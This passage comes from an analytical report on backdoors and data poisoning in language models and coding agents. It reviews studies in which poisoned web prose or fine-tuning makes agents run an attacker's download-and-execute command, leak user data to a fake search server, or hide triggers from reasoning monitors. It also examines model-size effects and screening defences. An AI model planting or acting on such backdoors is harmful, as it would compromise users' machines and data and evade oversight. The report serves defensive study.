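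With no description of the customer, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers were vulnerable. The figure rose to 27.2% when the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes in relative terms as almost 50%. DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, often after planning the program in its reasoning.

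Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so the Tibet figure means that 68 answers were vulnerable, compared with about 48 without the description. If the answers were independent, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time in a single comparison. Across 120 comparisons, chance alone would produce three or four such differences. CrowdStrike says that several descriptions, including some that mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, had statistically significant effects. A cluster of related topics is harder to attribute to chance, but CrowdStrike doesn't name its test or say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons.

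The Tibet prompt also adds two things to the baseline, an industrial control system and a location. A better comparison would be a prompt that mentions an industrial control system without a location, but CrowdStrike doesn't give a figure for that. Lawfare noted that equivalent figures for other companies' models were also missing, and could only assume that those models did better.

The automatic judge is less of a concern. It agreed with a human on 91% of 85 answers, and random errors would tend to hide a difference between two prompts. Its errors could create a difference only if it treated code that mentions Tibet more harshly than other code.

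Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that anyone planted it. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code for these groups. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to follow these rules taught it to associate certain names with something bad, which then affected its code. This would be an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow subject makes a model behave badly on others. Ordinary web text or poisoned documents could also have taught the model this association.

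Some details of DeepSeek-R1's behavior make a planted backdoor less likely. In CodeBreaker's most precise version, the trigger raised the share of insecure suggestions from almost zero to between 24% and 46%, and the model produced the one flaw that the attacker had chosen. DeepSeek-R1's code had a variety of flaws. One example stored secrets directly in the program and wasn't valid code, so it would be of little use to an attacker who wanted the victim to run it. But a backdoor can be weak or imprecise, as the targeted attack on GPT-2 was, so these details don't rule one out.

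A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers often showed even stronger effects. The tendency may therefore have passed to the smaller model through those answers, without anyone planting anything in its training data. Someone who adopts a model trained on another model's answers should test it separately, even if the original developer's data was clean.

Small effects like this take many samples to detect. A tester needs about 400 answers with the suspected phrase and 400 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% at the usual 5% significance level. For a backdoor as strong as CodeBreaker's, 11 answers with the trigger would give a 95% chance of seeing the payload at least once, if the tester knew the trigger and could recognise the disguised flaw.

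## Assess the risk that a coding agent runs a planted command

An agent's command takes effect as soon as it runs, whereas a programmer can read an insecure suggestion before accepting it, and the flaw usually does no harm until somebody exploits it. The software around the model, called a harness, gives it tools such as a terminal or a file editor. When the model asks to use one, the harness runs the request and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) points out that only the agent's privileges limit the damage, and these are often the same as the user's.

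An agent also reads files, logs and web pages that its user may never look at, so a trigger has more ways to reach the model. The user may not notice the payload either. In one example from Syros and colleagues, a user asks an agent to find leftover to-do notes in code. The agent runs the attacker's command alongside the search, and its reply mentions only the notes.

### An agent built on poisoned web text

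Hu and colleagues were the first to show that poisoned pretraining data alone can plant a backdoor of this kind. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, using the open Qwen3 design. In the main experiments, poison made up 0.1% of the tokens. The payload was a command that downloads a script from a fixed web address and runs it. The model learns only the address, so the attacker can replace the script even after the agent is in use.

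All the later training data were clean. Supervised fine-tuning used about 135,000 examples, half of them terminal work and half general questions, plus 15,000 examples of safe answers. Preference training used 9,369 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning used 200 terminal tasks that a program could check.

The finished agents answer a single request with a command and don't work through long tasks. Hu and colleagues gave them about 1,000 test prompts per trigger, on topics and in styles that did not appear in the poison, and sampled 32 answers to each. They counted a success whenever the payload appeared in an answer, but did not run it. They then used a language model to check a sample of these answers from the models trained on prose poison. It classified 98.5% of the payloads for one trigger and 93.7% for the other as commands that would download and run the script if pasted into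 a terminal.

### Prose worked better than example conversations

Hu and colleagues wrote the poison in two ways. The first was as invented conversations in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the payload. They used 32 public chat formats but left out the finished agent's format, which an outsider wouldn't know. The second was as ordinary prose that states as fact that the trigger requires the payload. In one such document, a programmer describes a routine fix and mentions that a certain file path now requires running the command as a setup step.

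The prose was much more effective than the conversations. In the 4B model after all training, Pass@32 was 92.7% for prose and 3.2% for conversations when the trigger was a file path, and 10.5% and 0.0% when it was a rare string.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns a pattern of reply from the poisoned conversations, which later training on clean conversations overwrites. From the poisoned prose it learns something closer to a belief, which it can apply in a format it never saw in the poison. They did not test this explanation directly, and the two sets of poison differed in other ways, including the number of styles (50 for the prose and 20 for the conversations). An attacker who guessed the right chat format might also do better with conversations. A developer who removed everything that looked like a chat log would still leave the prose in the data, which was the more effective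 poison in their tests.

### File paths and a rare string

One trigger was a rare string of ten unusual punctuation marks. Another was any file path containing the ordinary string "anthropic". Such paths could occur naturally on Anthropic's machines, but the researchers invented all the ones they used.

The table shows the results for prose poison after all training. Each average covers three runs with different random seeds.

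| Trigger | Model | Pass@32 | Range of Pass@32 | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7B | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4B | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4B | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% | 1.8% |

The averages rise with model size for both triggers, but runs of the same size vary widely. With file paths, the best 0.6B run had a higher Pass@32 than the worst 1.7B run.

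The 4B models generalized to paths that had never appeared in the poison. After fine-tuning, Pass@32 was 92.0% for these paths and 92.2% for paths that had appeared in it. The position of the rare string mattered little. Pass@32 was 10.5% when the string was inside a message or log excerpt and 12.5% when it was at a random point in the request.

The gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may not be due to the triggers alone, because the two triggers came with different kinds of request. The file-path prompts asked the agent to set something up, in one example with a remote script. The rare-string prompts asked for unrelated jobs, such as checking which files had changed, and the researchers excluded any that involved downloading or installing. An agent could plausibly run a downloaded script to complete a setup request, but doing so would make no sense when it was asked about file dates.

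Unpoisoned models never produced the attacker's command on these prompts. Poisoned models produced it in 0.0% of answers to 300 ordinary requests for commands, at every stage of post-training. The rate was almost as low on the rare-string tasks when the string was removed or replaced.

These controls did not include setup requests with paths that name another company, so the file-path backdoor could respond to more requests than the attacker intended. That would put more users at risk but also make the backdoor easier to discover.

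Tests of general ability don't reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model.

### The chance on a single request

A Pass@32 of 92.7% is compatible with very different risks on a single try. If every answer had the same chance p of containing the payload, that chance would be

$$p = 1 - (1 - 0.927)^{1/32} \approx 0.08$$

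The measured Pass@1 is 50.9%, more than six times as high. As with the rare string, the payloads were unevenly spread across prompts. About 7% of prompts never produced a payload in 32 tries, and the rest produced one in about 55% of tries on average (0.509/0.927).

A user whose request contains the right kind of path therefore has a roughly even chance of getting the attacker's command on the first try. If the request contains the rare string instead, the chance is about one in 55.

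The high rate also helps a tester whose prompts contain the trigger. At 50.9% per request, five different setup requests would have a 97% chance of producing the payload at least once. A company that tested the agent on its own file system might include the trigger without knowing it, while the developer, testing on other machines, might never include it.

### The backdoor appears after fine-tuning

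The next table gives the average Pass@32 at the end of each training stage, again for prose poison at 0.1%.

| Trigger | Model | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6B | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| File path | 1.7B | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| File path | 4B | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
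| Rare string | 1.7B | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Rare string | 4B | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues think the figures were low after pretraining because the models had not yet learned the chat format. Clean fine-tuning taught them the format, and the backdoor then appeared in their answers.

A pretrained model that rarely produces the payload may still be unsafe to build on. One 4B model produced it on 1.3% of file-path prompts after pretraining, but every 4B model did so on at least 83.8% after fine-tuning. Someone who adopts a pretrained model should test it again once it can follow instructions.

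### Smaller amounts of poison

Here, a poison rate of 0.1% meant 500,000 documents, or about 100 million tokens. At the 0.13% success rate Graf and colleagues estimated for planted comments, an attacker would have to try nearly 400 million pages to plant that many documents, far more than the million they considered feasible.

Hu and colleagues also trained the 4B model with less poison, using prose and the rare string. Each row shows a single run, measured after all training.

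| Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Pass@32 | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The first row shows the best of the three main runs, which averaged 10.5%, so it exaggerates the drop. The attack succeeded on about six more prompts in 1,000 with the smallest amount of poison than with the middle amount, a difference that could easily be chance. On the same tasks without the trigger, neither of the two models with less poison produced the payload.

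The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, yet the command appeared in only about 22 of 32,000 answers. Souly and colleagues needed only 420,000 tokens for their gibberish backdoor, so similar amounts of poisoned text can evidently have very different effects. The difference can't be attributed to the payload alone, because the gibberish documents were about eight times as long and Souly and colleagues measured their effect straight after pretraining.

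Nobody has established how many poisoned documents the more dangerous file-path trigger needs. In the 4B model, 250 documents failed and 500,000 worked, and Hu and colleagues tested nothing in between. In the 1.7B model, 2,500 documents had no effect by the end of training. An attacker might be able to plant a few thousand documents but not hundreds of thousands, so the range untested in the 4B model includes the amounts that matter most.

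Another run makes it harder to extrapolate from either the number of poisoned documents or their rate in the training data. A 1.7B model trained on 40 billion tokens, with 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, reached a Pass@32 of 20.8%. A model of the same size averaged 4.0% with 500,000 poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens, which is also a higher rate. Chance differences between runs may explain this, or the smaller amount of clean text may have helped the attacker.

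Even the strongest results apply only to a fixed command and a simple agent. Hu and colleagues did not show that web text could teach a model to adapt its command to the machine it runs on, or to insert a different flaw into each program it edits.

### Attackers who control fine-tuning

Syros and colleagues studied more realistic agents, but their attacker needs far more access than someone who publishes web pages has. The attacker fine-tunes a finished open model, choosing both the training data and the method, and offers the result for download. The victim then runs it in an ordinary coding harness.

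The researchers started with versions of Qwen3.5 with 4 and 9 billion parameters and about 2,400 clean records of an agent solving coding tasks. They added poisoned records, in which the result of a tool call contains a trigger and the model responds with the payload. Each poisoned record had a matching clean one, to teach the model not to produce the payload without the trigger. They tried payloads that deleted the user's working files, leaked every command the user typed, or gave the attacker remote control of the machine.

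The researchers calculate the poison rate as a percentage of the original clean records. At the 50% rate, they added 1,200 poisoned records and 1,200 matching clean ones to the original 2,400, so a quarter of the final training set was poisoned. The backdoors worked in 84.1% to 94.8% of trials on five open-source projects that were not in the training data. At the 25% rate, they worked in 32.7% to 63.4%. In tests at rates of 10% or less with the payload that leaks commands, the backdoor never worked on these projects, although it sometimes worked on tasks like those in training.

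These models reason in text before they act. In the successful attack, the model writes that it has noticed the trigger and will produce the payload. When the poisoned training records left out such statements, success on unfamiliar projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger. A person or program that reads the reasoning could therefore catch this version of the attack, but Syros and colleagues cite other work in which a poisoned model's reasoning looks harmless. Hu and colleagues limited their agents' answers to 256 tokens, so it is unclear how well a backdoor planted through web text would work in an agent that reasons at length.

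The choice of harness also affects the risk. Syros and colleagues made the poisoned records with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The same backdoor then worked in other harnesses, though less often:

| Model | Claude Code | Pi | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 97.0% | 74.0% | 37.3% |
| 9B | 91.0% | 77.0% | 63.0% |

A backdoor's trigger can also depend on whether a particular Claude Code tool is available. In tests, such a backdoor worked in 62.8% of trials on the smaller model and 95.0% on the larger when the harness included that tool, and in none when it didn't. Someone testing a downloaded model should therefore use the harness and tools they intend to deploy.

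Someone choosing between models by their test scores could pick a poisoned one. After a short round of reinforcement learning, the smaller backdoored model scored 35.6% on a test of terminal tasks, while the original scored 31.0%. The original had not received the extra training, so this doesn't rule out that the backdoor hurt performance. The larger backdoored model still scored below its original.

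In November 2026, Minnich and colleagues, three of whom worked on *Kerkoporta*, also warned about poisoned datasets. Anyone can upload one without access to a developer's systems, but the developer has to select it for fine-tuning, whereas a web page can enter pretraining without anybody choosing it.

Stealing data through an agent's tools takes still more preparation. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes an attacker who distributes a model fine-tuned for a particular profession and runs a server that poses as a search service. The trigger is a set of one to five words that occur naturally in that field, such as the name of a dementia drug. When a question contains them, the agent retrieves its stored information about the user and sends it to the server disguised as a search request.

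The server's reply can then steer the conversation towards information the attacker still lacks. To learn a user's location, it might return a true statement that internet speeds vary by region, prompting the backdoored model to ask where the user is. The reply can also include the trigger words, so that the model repeats them and the backdoor stays active in later turns. Zhang and Pei planted the backdoor through fine-tuning, with 2,500 examples for each set of trigger words, so their attack is not evidence that web text could plant the same behaviour.

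An attacker who can change the model's parameters directly may not need poisoned training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons could plant a short payload in a capable agent. Microsoft also found that agents built on the most advanced models can detect these edits.

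## Judge whether a larger model is at greater risk

The claim that larger models are easier to backdoor can mean three things, any of which could be true without the others. A larger model may learn a backdoor from fewer poisoned examples. It may keep the backdoor through later clean training that would erase it from a smaller model. Its developer also usually collects more text to train it, which gives attackers more places to plant poisoned examples.

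Each claim implies greater risk only under further assumptions. If a large model can learn a backdoor from 50 poisoned documents and a small one needs 250, an attacker who gets 100 into the data succeeds only against the large model, provided that the additional clean text it trains on doesn't cancel the advantage. Better persistence matters only if the model learned the backdoor and models of both sizes go through similar later training. The argument from larger datasets holds only if the number of poisoned documents needed stays roughly constant and the additional text comes from pages outsiders can write on. It concerns the dataset more than the model, since a developer who trains a small and a large model on the same corpus exposes both to the same poison.

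### Learning from the same fine-tuning data

Early evidence was mixed. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned T5, an older open model, in sizes of 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. They added 100 poisoned examples to the training data to make the models label any text that mentioned James Bond as positive. The 3B and 11B models mislabelled nearly all negative test sentences about Bond, more than twice the rate of the 770M model. Larger models also needed fewer passes through the data to reach the same error rate.

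In a second experiment, by contrast, the larger model was less affected. Wan and colleagues taught the models to give useless answers to any task whose text contained the trigger. The trigger lowered the 770M model's average test score by 36.9 points and the 11B model's by 25.0.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, considered this insufficient evidence because it covered only three sizes from one series and had no error bars. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, from eight series: Gemma and Gemma 2; Llama 2, 3 and 3.1; Qwen 1.5 and 2; and Yi 1.5. Every dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 were poisoned, so at each poisoning level, models of all sizes saw the same number and proportion of poisoned examples and the same clean data.

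The experiments covered three threat models. In the first, a malicious user hides helpful answers to harmful requests among harmless book excerpts, to undo a model's safety training without alerting the company that hosts it. In the second, a company that wants a balanced news editor unintentionally collects articles that lean one way. The experiments imitated this with hostile commentary about Joe Biden. In the third, an attacker plants text on the web to create a backdoor. The training data pairs prompts that give the year as 2024 with secure code, and prompts that give it as 2025 with code open to cross-site scripting. Only this dataset has a trigger that switches the model between good and bad behaviour.

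GPT-4o mini helped to grade the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1 for harmful requests and from −1 to 1 for the other two datasets. The learned score is the grade after fine-tuning minus the grade before it. Bowen and colleagues then estimated how it depends on size:

$$\text{Learned score} = \alpha_s + \gamma_p + \beta \log N$$

Here N is the number of parameters, and α_s and γ_p give each series and each poison rate its own starting level. A positive β means that larger models learned more of the bad behaviour. The table gives the results after five passes through the data. Its third column assumes natural logarithms, so a tenfold increase in size adds 2.3β.

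| Dataset | β | Rise for a model ten times larger | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.09 | 0.022 |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.06 | 0.129 |

The evidence is weakest for the only true backdoor. A rise of 0.06 is small on a scale that spans two points, and chance alone would produce a slope at least this far from zero about 13% of the time. When the researchers left out Gemma 2, the slope became significant after every pass except the first. But they had already seen that Gemma 2 went against their hypothesis, so the stronger result deserves little trust.

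Larger versions of Gemma 2 seemed to learn less from the poison. After correcting for having singled out the series because it looked unusual, the researchers still put the probability of a reversed trend at about 96% for harmful requests and over 99.9% for political bias, but only 64% for the code backdoor. They suggest that distillation, in which a model learns from another model's output, might explain the reversal. The smallest Gemma 2 may also be unusually easy to poison, since poisoning affected it more than other models of similar size.

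They also fine-tuned four GPT models through OpenAI's public service. Most did not learn the code backdoor. GPT-4o mini learned it moderately well with 100 poisoned examples, while the more capable GPT-4o did not.

All of this evidence comes from fine-tuning models that newer ones have since replaced. The lowest nonzero poison rate was 0.5%, thousands of times the share that 250 poisoned documents made up in the pretraining data of Souly and colleagues' 13B model. Bowen and colleagues found no sign that the effect of model size on the code backdoor changed with the poison rate, but they could only check rates between 0.5% and 2%.

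They also didn't directly measure how many poisoned examples it takes to plant a backdoor in each size of model. Lelle (2026) did so for two sizes of Qwen 2.5 in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. The models were trained to flag prompt injections, using 546 clean examples plus a varying number of poisoned ones that taught them to pass any prompt containing a certain phrase.

| Poisoned examples | 1.5B model | 7B model |
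|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 58% |
| 15 | 31% | close to 100% |
| 25 | 100% | close to 100% |

The larger model clearly needed fewer examples, but this result compares only two models on a task with one-word answers. A similar trend appears in code generation. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) poisoned the fine-tuning of models that write Verilog, a language for designing chips, and average attack success rose from 78.6% at 0.5 billion parameters to 94.2% at 14 billion.

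The fine-tuning method may account for part of these differences. Bowen and colleagues and Lelle both used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. A setting called the rank controls how many it adds, and at the same rank a larger model gets more. When Lelle halved the rank on the 1.5B model, attacks with 25 poisoned examples succeeded only 52.8% of the time on average, while accuracy on clean prompts barely changed. Some of the apparent effect of model size could therefore come from the number of parameters being trained.

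### Pretraining, where clean text grows with the model

Fine-tuning experiments usually use the same clean data for models of every size. In pretraining, a larger model normally reads more clean data, which might cancel any advantage it has in learning a backdoor. Souly and colleagues increased model size and clean data together, and 250 documents were enough to plant the gibberish backdoor at every size up to 13 billion parameters.

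They read this as consistent with the findings of Bowen and colleagues. If extra clean text weakens a backdoor at all, the larger models must have offset that by learning more from each poisoned document. But in their own tests, halving or doubling a model's clean text made little difference, so the larger models had little to offset. They also tested no number of poisoned documents between 100 and 250, so their results can't rule out a moderate effect of size.

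Model size does seem to affect how much general damage corrupted text causes. Halder and colleagues compared models at matched points in training and modeled the damage Δ at poison rate ε as a power law, Δ ≈ Cεᵃ. Both C and a increased with model size. A higher C means more damage, but a higher a makes the damage shrink faster as ε falls, so the larger models' disadvantage would narrow at low poison rates and might reverse.

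### Keeping a backdoor through later training

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens. They tested the models after post-training, and testing only at that stage can't separate how well a model learned a backdoor from how well it kept it. Only the attack that made the model repeat its prompt, which might contain private information, grew clearly stronger with size. On the 604M model, the trigger extracted slightly less of the prompt than an ordinary handwritten request did, and on the larger models it extracted more. The gibberish attack already worked on nearly every prompt in some models, so a difference between sizes would be hard to detect.

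Hu and colleagues also kept the clean text constant, and their agents' backdoors grew stronger with model size up to 4 billion parameters. With the file-path trigger, most of the gap between sizes appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning, and later stages changed it little. This pattern is at least as consistent with larger models learning the backdoor better as with them retaining it better.

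Graf and colleagues tested the same models before and after clean fine-tuning, and found that larger ones kept less of the poison. They trained five models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each on about 40 tokens per parameter. The poison consisted of short comments praising one company over its rival, using the pairs Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 questions with answers, put 40 of them into the training data repeatedly, and kept 20 for testing.

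The test compared the probability the model assigned to an answer favouring the promoted company with the probability it assigned to the same answer with the company names swapped. The table shows how many percentage points more often the poisoned model gave the higher probability to the answer favouring the promoted company than a clean model of the same size did. Percentages in the headings are shares of the pretraining tokens.

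| Model | After pretraining, 0.001% poison | After pretraining, 0.1% poison | After fine-tuning, 0.001% poison | After fine-tuning, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150M | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260M | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709M | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3B | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the poison shifted every pretrained model by about the same amount. Clean fine-tuning then left 40% of the shift in the smallest model and 14% or less in the two largest. When the comments had no question and answer labels, the shift after fine-tuning fell from 9.0 points at 65M parameters to −0.3 at 1.3B. At a rate of 0.001%, the shift after fine-tuning showed no steady trend with model size, and with so few test questions, differences of a point or two may well be noise.

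The rising figures in the first column aren't good evidence that larger models learn from less poison, because a fixed rate gave the largest model 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest. It is fairer to compare models trained on similar numbers of poisoned tokens. The 65M model at a rate of 0.01% and the 709M model at 0.001% were each trained on nearly 0.3 million, and they shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points. With about half a million, the 150M model shifted by 16.0 points and the 1.3B model by 11.2. For this kind of poison, larger models trained on proportionally more clean text don't seem to need fewer poisoned examples.

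These comments had no trigger, so the results have limited bearing on backdoors. The results show that the same clean fine-tuning can erase more of what a larger model learned from poisoned web text, but not whether it would erase a rule that applies only when a trigger appears. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations changes how a model answers ordinary questions, such as one about two car makers. It affects a rule about a rare string less directly, because the string never appears in those conversations. The test also measured which of two answers a model assigned the higher probability, and a small shift in probability may not change what the model writes.

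The decline may not continue in larger models, either. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested a similar attack without a trigger. After post-training, their models still favoured the promoted products and false facts, with no clear pattern by model size.

Clean training can also remove a backdoor with a trigger at every size tested. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) used poisoned fine-tuning examples to make four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase was present. Training on clean preference data, with either of two common methods, then brought the attack's success rate close to zero in all four. This was an unusually direct remedy, because the data taught the models to refuse harmful requests, the opposite of what the backdoor had taught them. Since almost none of the backdoor survived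 at any size, the experiment can't show whether larger models retain more of it.

People who claim that larger models retain backdoors better usually cite *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study of backdoors planted by fine-tuning. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) reports success rates of 86.5% to 95.7% after renewed safety training in three models of 27 to 70 billion parameters. Those models come from different families, so the results can't isolate the effect of size.

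### What each experiment held constant

Much of the disagreement comes from experiments that compared different things. In the table, "all data" means models of every size received the same poison count, poison rate and clean data.

| Study | Sizes | Same at every size | Payload | Tested after | Effect of larger size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 770M–11B | All data | Positive label | Fine-tuning | Stronger |
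| Wan and colleagues | 770M–11B | All data | Useless answers | Fine-tuning | Weaker at 11B |
| Bowen and colleagues | 1.5B–72B | All data | Harmful answers, bias, insecure code | Fine-tuning | Mostly stronger, uncertain for code |
| Lelle | 1.5B and 7B | Clean data | False "benign" label | Fine-tuning | Fewer examples needed |
| Souly and colleagues | 600M–13B | Poison count | Gibberish | Pretraining | About the same |
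| Zhang and colleagues | 604M–7B | All data | Four payloads | Post-training | Stronger for one |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6B–4B | All data | Terminal command | Post-training | Stronger |
| Graf and colleagues | 65M–1.3B | Poison rate | Brand preference | Pretraining | About the same at 0.1% |
| Graf and colleagues | 65M–1.3B | Poison rate | Brand preference | Fine-tuning | Weaker at 0.1% |
| Sanderson and colleagues | 1.7B–8B | All data | Harmful answers | Preference training | None visible |

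Larger models usually learned more from poisoned text when every size trained on identical data. This difference is much harder to find when larger models also train on more clean text, as they often do in practice. Hu and colleagues trained their 4B model on no more clean text than their 0.6B model, so their experiments may exaggerate how much more vulnerable a larger production model would be.

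The size of the largest model tested also depends on the claim. Comparisons of how models of different sizes learn from poisoned data include models of up to 72 billion parameters in fine-tuning, but only 13 billion in pretraining. Comparisons of whether poison from pretraining survives post-training stop at 7 billion for chatbots and 4 billion for agents that run commands. As of late 2026, no published comparison seems to have tested larger models in any of these settings. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, so any conclusion about a model of that size is an extrapolation.

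### Why size might matter

The most common explanation is that larger models are more sample-efficient. They generally need fewer examples to learn ordinary text equally well, and the same may be true of poisoned examples. Wan and colleagues' James Bond results and Lelle's results fit this explanation but don't show that sample efficiency is the cause. Sample efficiency should also help a larger model learn from clean examples. That could be why clean fine-tuning removed more of the brand preference from Graf and colleagues' larger models, although nobody has tested this.

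Bowen and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that safety training is easier to remove from larger models. To test this, they propose checking whether larger size speeds up learning more for harmful behaviour than for harmless behaviour. If it speeds up both equally, larger models' greater sample efficiency is enough to explain the trend. They did not run this test. Their explanation also wouldn't account for brand preferences or gibberish, which safety training doesn't specifically target.

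*Semantic Consensus Decoding* attributes its trend to a greater capacity to memorise patterns. Lelle's rank experiment comes closest to testing this, because it changed the number of trained parameters while keeping the underlying model the same. More trained parameters made the backdoor stronger. But adding parameters to a LoRA adapter is not the same as using a larger pretrained model, which also differs in what it learned in pretraining.

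Hu and colleagues hypothesise that larger models are better at retaining a rare association, such as one between a string and a command, through post-training, but they did not test this. A test would have to measure how strongly each model holds the association before post-training, in a format the model has already learned, and then compare how much remains afterward. Their measurements after pretraining can't be used for this comparison because the models had not yet learned the chat format.

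### More text, more places to plant it

Souly and colleagues argue that attacks get easier as datasets grow, because the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant while the places to plant them increase in proportion to the dataset. Their experiments support the first premise. The second comes from reasoning about the web, and they did not measure it.

A simple model shows how it could work. Suppose K poisoned documents have passed the filters into a pool of P tokens, and a developer trains on a random sample of T tokens from that pool. The expected number of poisoned documents in the sample is

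$$n = K \cdot \frac{T}{P}$$

Suppose a pool of 10 trillion tokens contains 1,000 poisoned documents. Training data of 260 billion tokens drawn from that pool would include about 26 of them, and training data of 5.9 trillion tokens would include about 590. The poison rate is the same, but only the larger amount of training data would include more than the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor that produces gibberish.

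The growth stops once a developer uses the entire pool. The developer can then repeat pages, which shows the model each poisoned document again, or loosen the filters, which admits pages that a smaller project would have rejected. Synthetic text and licensed books add tokens without giving attackers more places to plant text, though a model that generates synthetic text from poisoned pages could reproduce some of the poison. A larger dataset doesn't help an attacker who targets a source that nearly every developer includes in full, such as Wikipedia.

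Someone choosing between a small and a large model from the same series should therefore find out how many tokens each was trained on and where the text came from. Parameter counts alone don't show the number of training tokens, because developers sometimes train small models on as much text as large ones.

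## Screen the data before training

Developers can't stop strangers from publishing poisoned text, but they can choose which text a model trains on. Most defences at this stage are filters that remove suspicious documents. A filter's recall is the share of poisoned documents it removes, and its false alarm rate is the share of clean documents it removes.

### How good a filter has to be

If n poisoned documents reach a filter with recall r, the number left afterwards is

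$$n_{\text{left}} = n(1 - r)$$

| Poisoned documents before filtering | Left at 50% recall | Left at 90% recall | Left at 99% recall | Recall needed to leave 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 125 | 25 | 2 or 3 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 10 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

No experiment has found a number of poisoned documents below which poisoning is harmless. The gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested in pretraining failed with 100, but another payload might need fewer.

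An attacker can also make up for a filter by planting more documents. They need ten times as many if the filter has 90% recall, and a hundred times as many if it has 99%. The filter may still stop them if they can't plant that many. At the inclusion rate estimated for planted comments, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into Olmo 3's corpus. Adding a filter with 90% recall would raise that to 1.9 million pages, more than the million that Graf and colleagues considered feasible.

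False alarms can leave too many documents for people to check by hand. In a corpus of one billion documents, a filter with a 1% false alarm rate would discard about ten million clean ones. If the corpus held 10,000 poisoned documents and the filter removed 99% of them, only about one in 1,000 discarded documents would be poisoned. But a developer may not need to check them. Olmo 3's pipeline already discards more than 96% of the pages it starts with, so losing another 1% does little harm unless the losses fall mainly on something scarce, such as text in a language with few web pages.

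### Sources, comments and snapshots

Choosing sources comes before any filtering. Licensed books and edited websites give outsiders fewer places to plant text than an open crawl, but they supply less text and less variety. Choosing them does not protect against poison inside a trusted source, such as a timed edit to Wikipedia or a comment under a newspaper article.

If a team stores each document's web address, crawl date and cryptographic hash, it can remove everything from a source that later turns out to be poisoned, although these records don't detect the poison. Keeping them mostly requires extra storage space.

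Graf and colleagues propose three further measures but tested none of them. One is to treat comments separately when converting a page to plain text, because the later filters score only whole pages. A developer could drop comments or filter them more strictly. Dropping them would lose useful discussions, and it wouldn't affect an attacker who publishes articles on their own site.

Another proposal is to flag pages that accept posts without an account, or to give those pages less weight in training. Going by Graf and colleagues' counts of pages with comments and of those open to anonymous posts, this would affect less than 1% of crawled pages. Attackers could respond by registering accounts, but that would at least slow them down. Website owners can also help by requiring accounts or limiting how fast people can post. Of the pages with comments, 85% run on WordPress, so a change to its default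 settings could reach many sites at once.

The third proposal is to compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. This can't check pages that were crawled only once, and it misses poison already present in the first copy. Most new comments are harmless, so this signal alone would produce many false alarms. Searching for similar comments that appeared on many unrelated sites between two crawls might work better.

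### Duplicates, quality and perplexity

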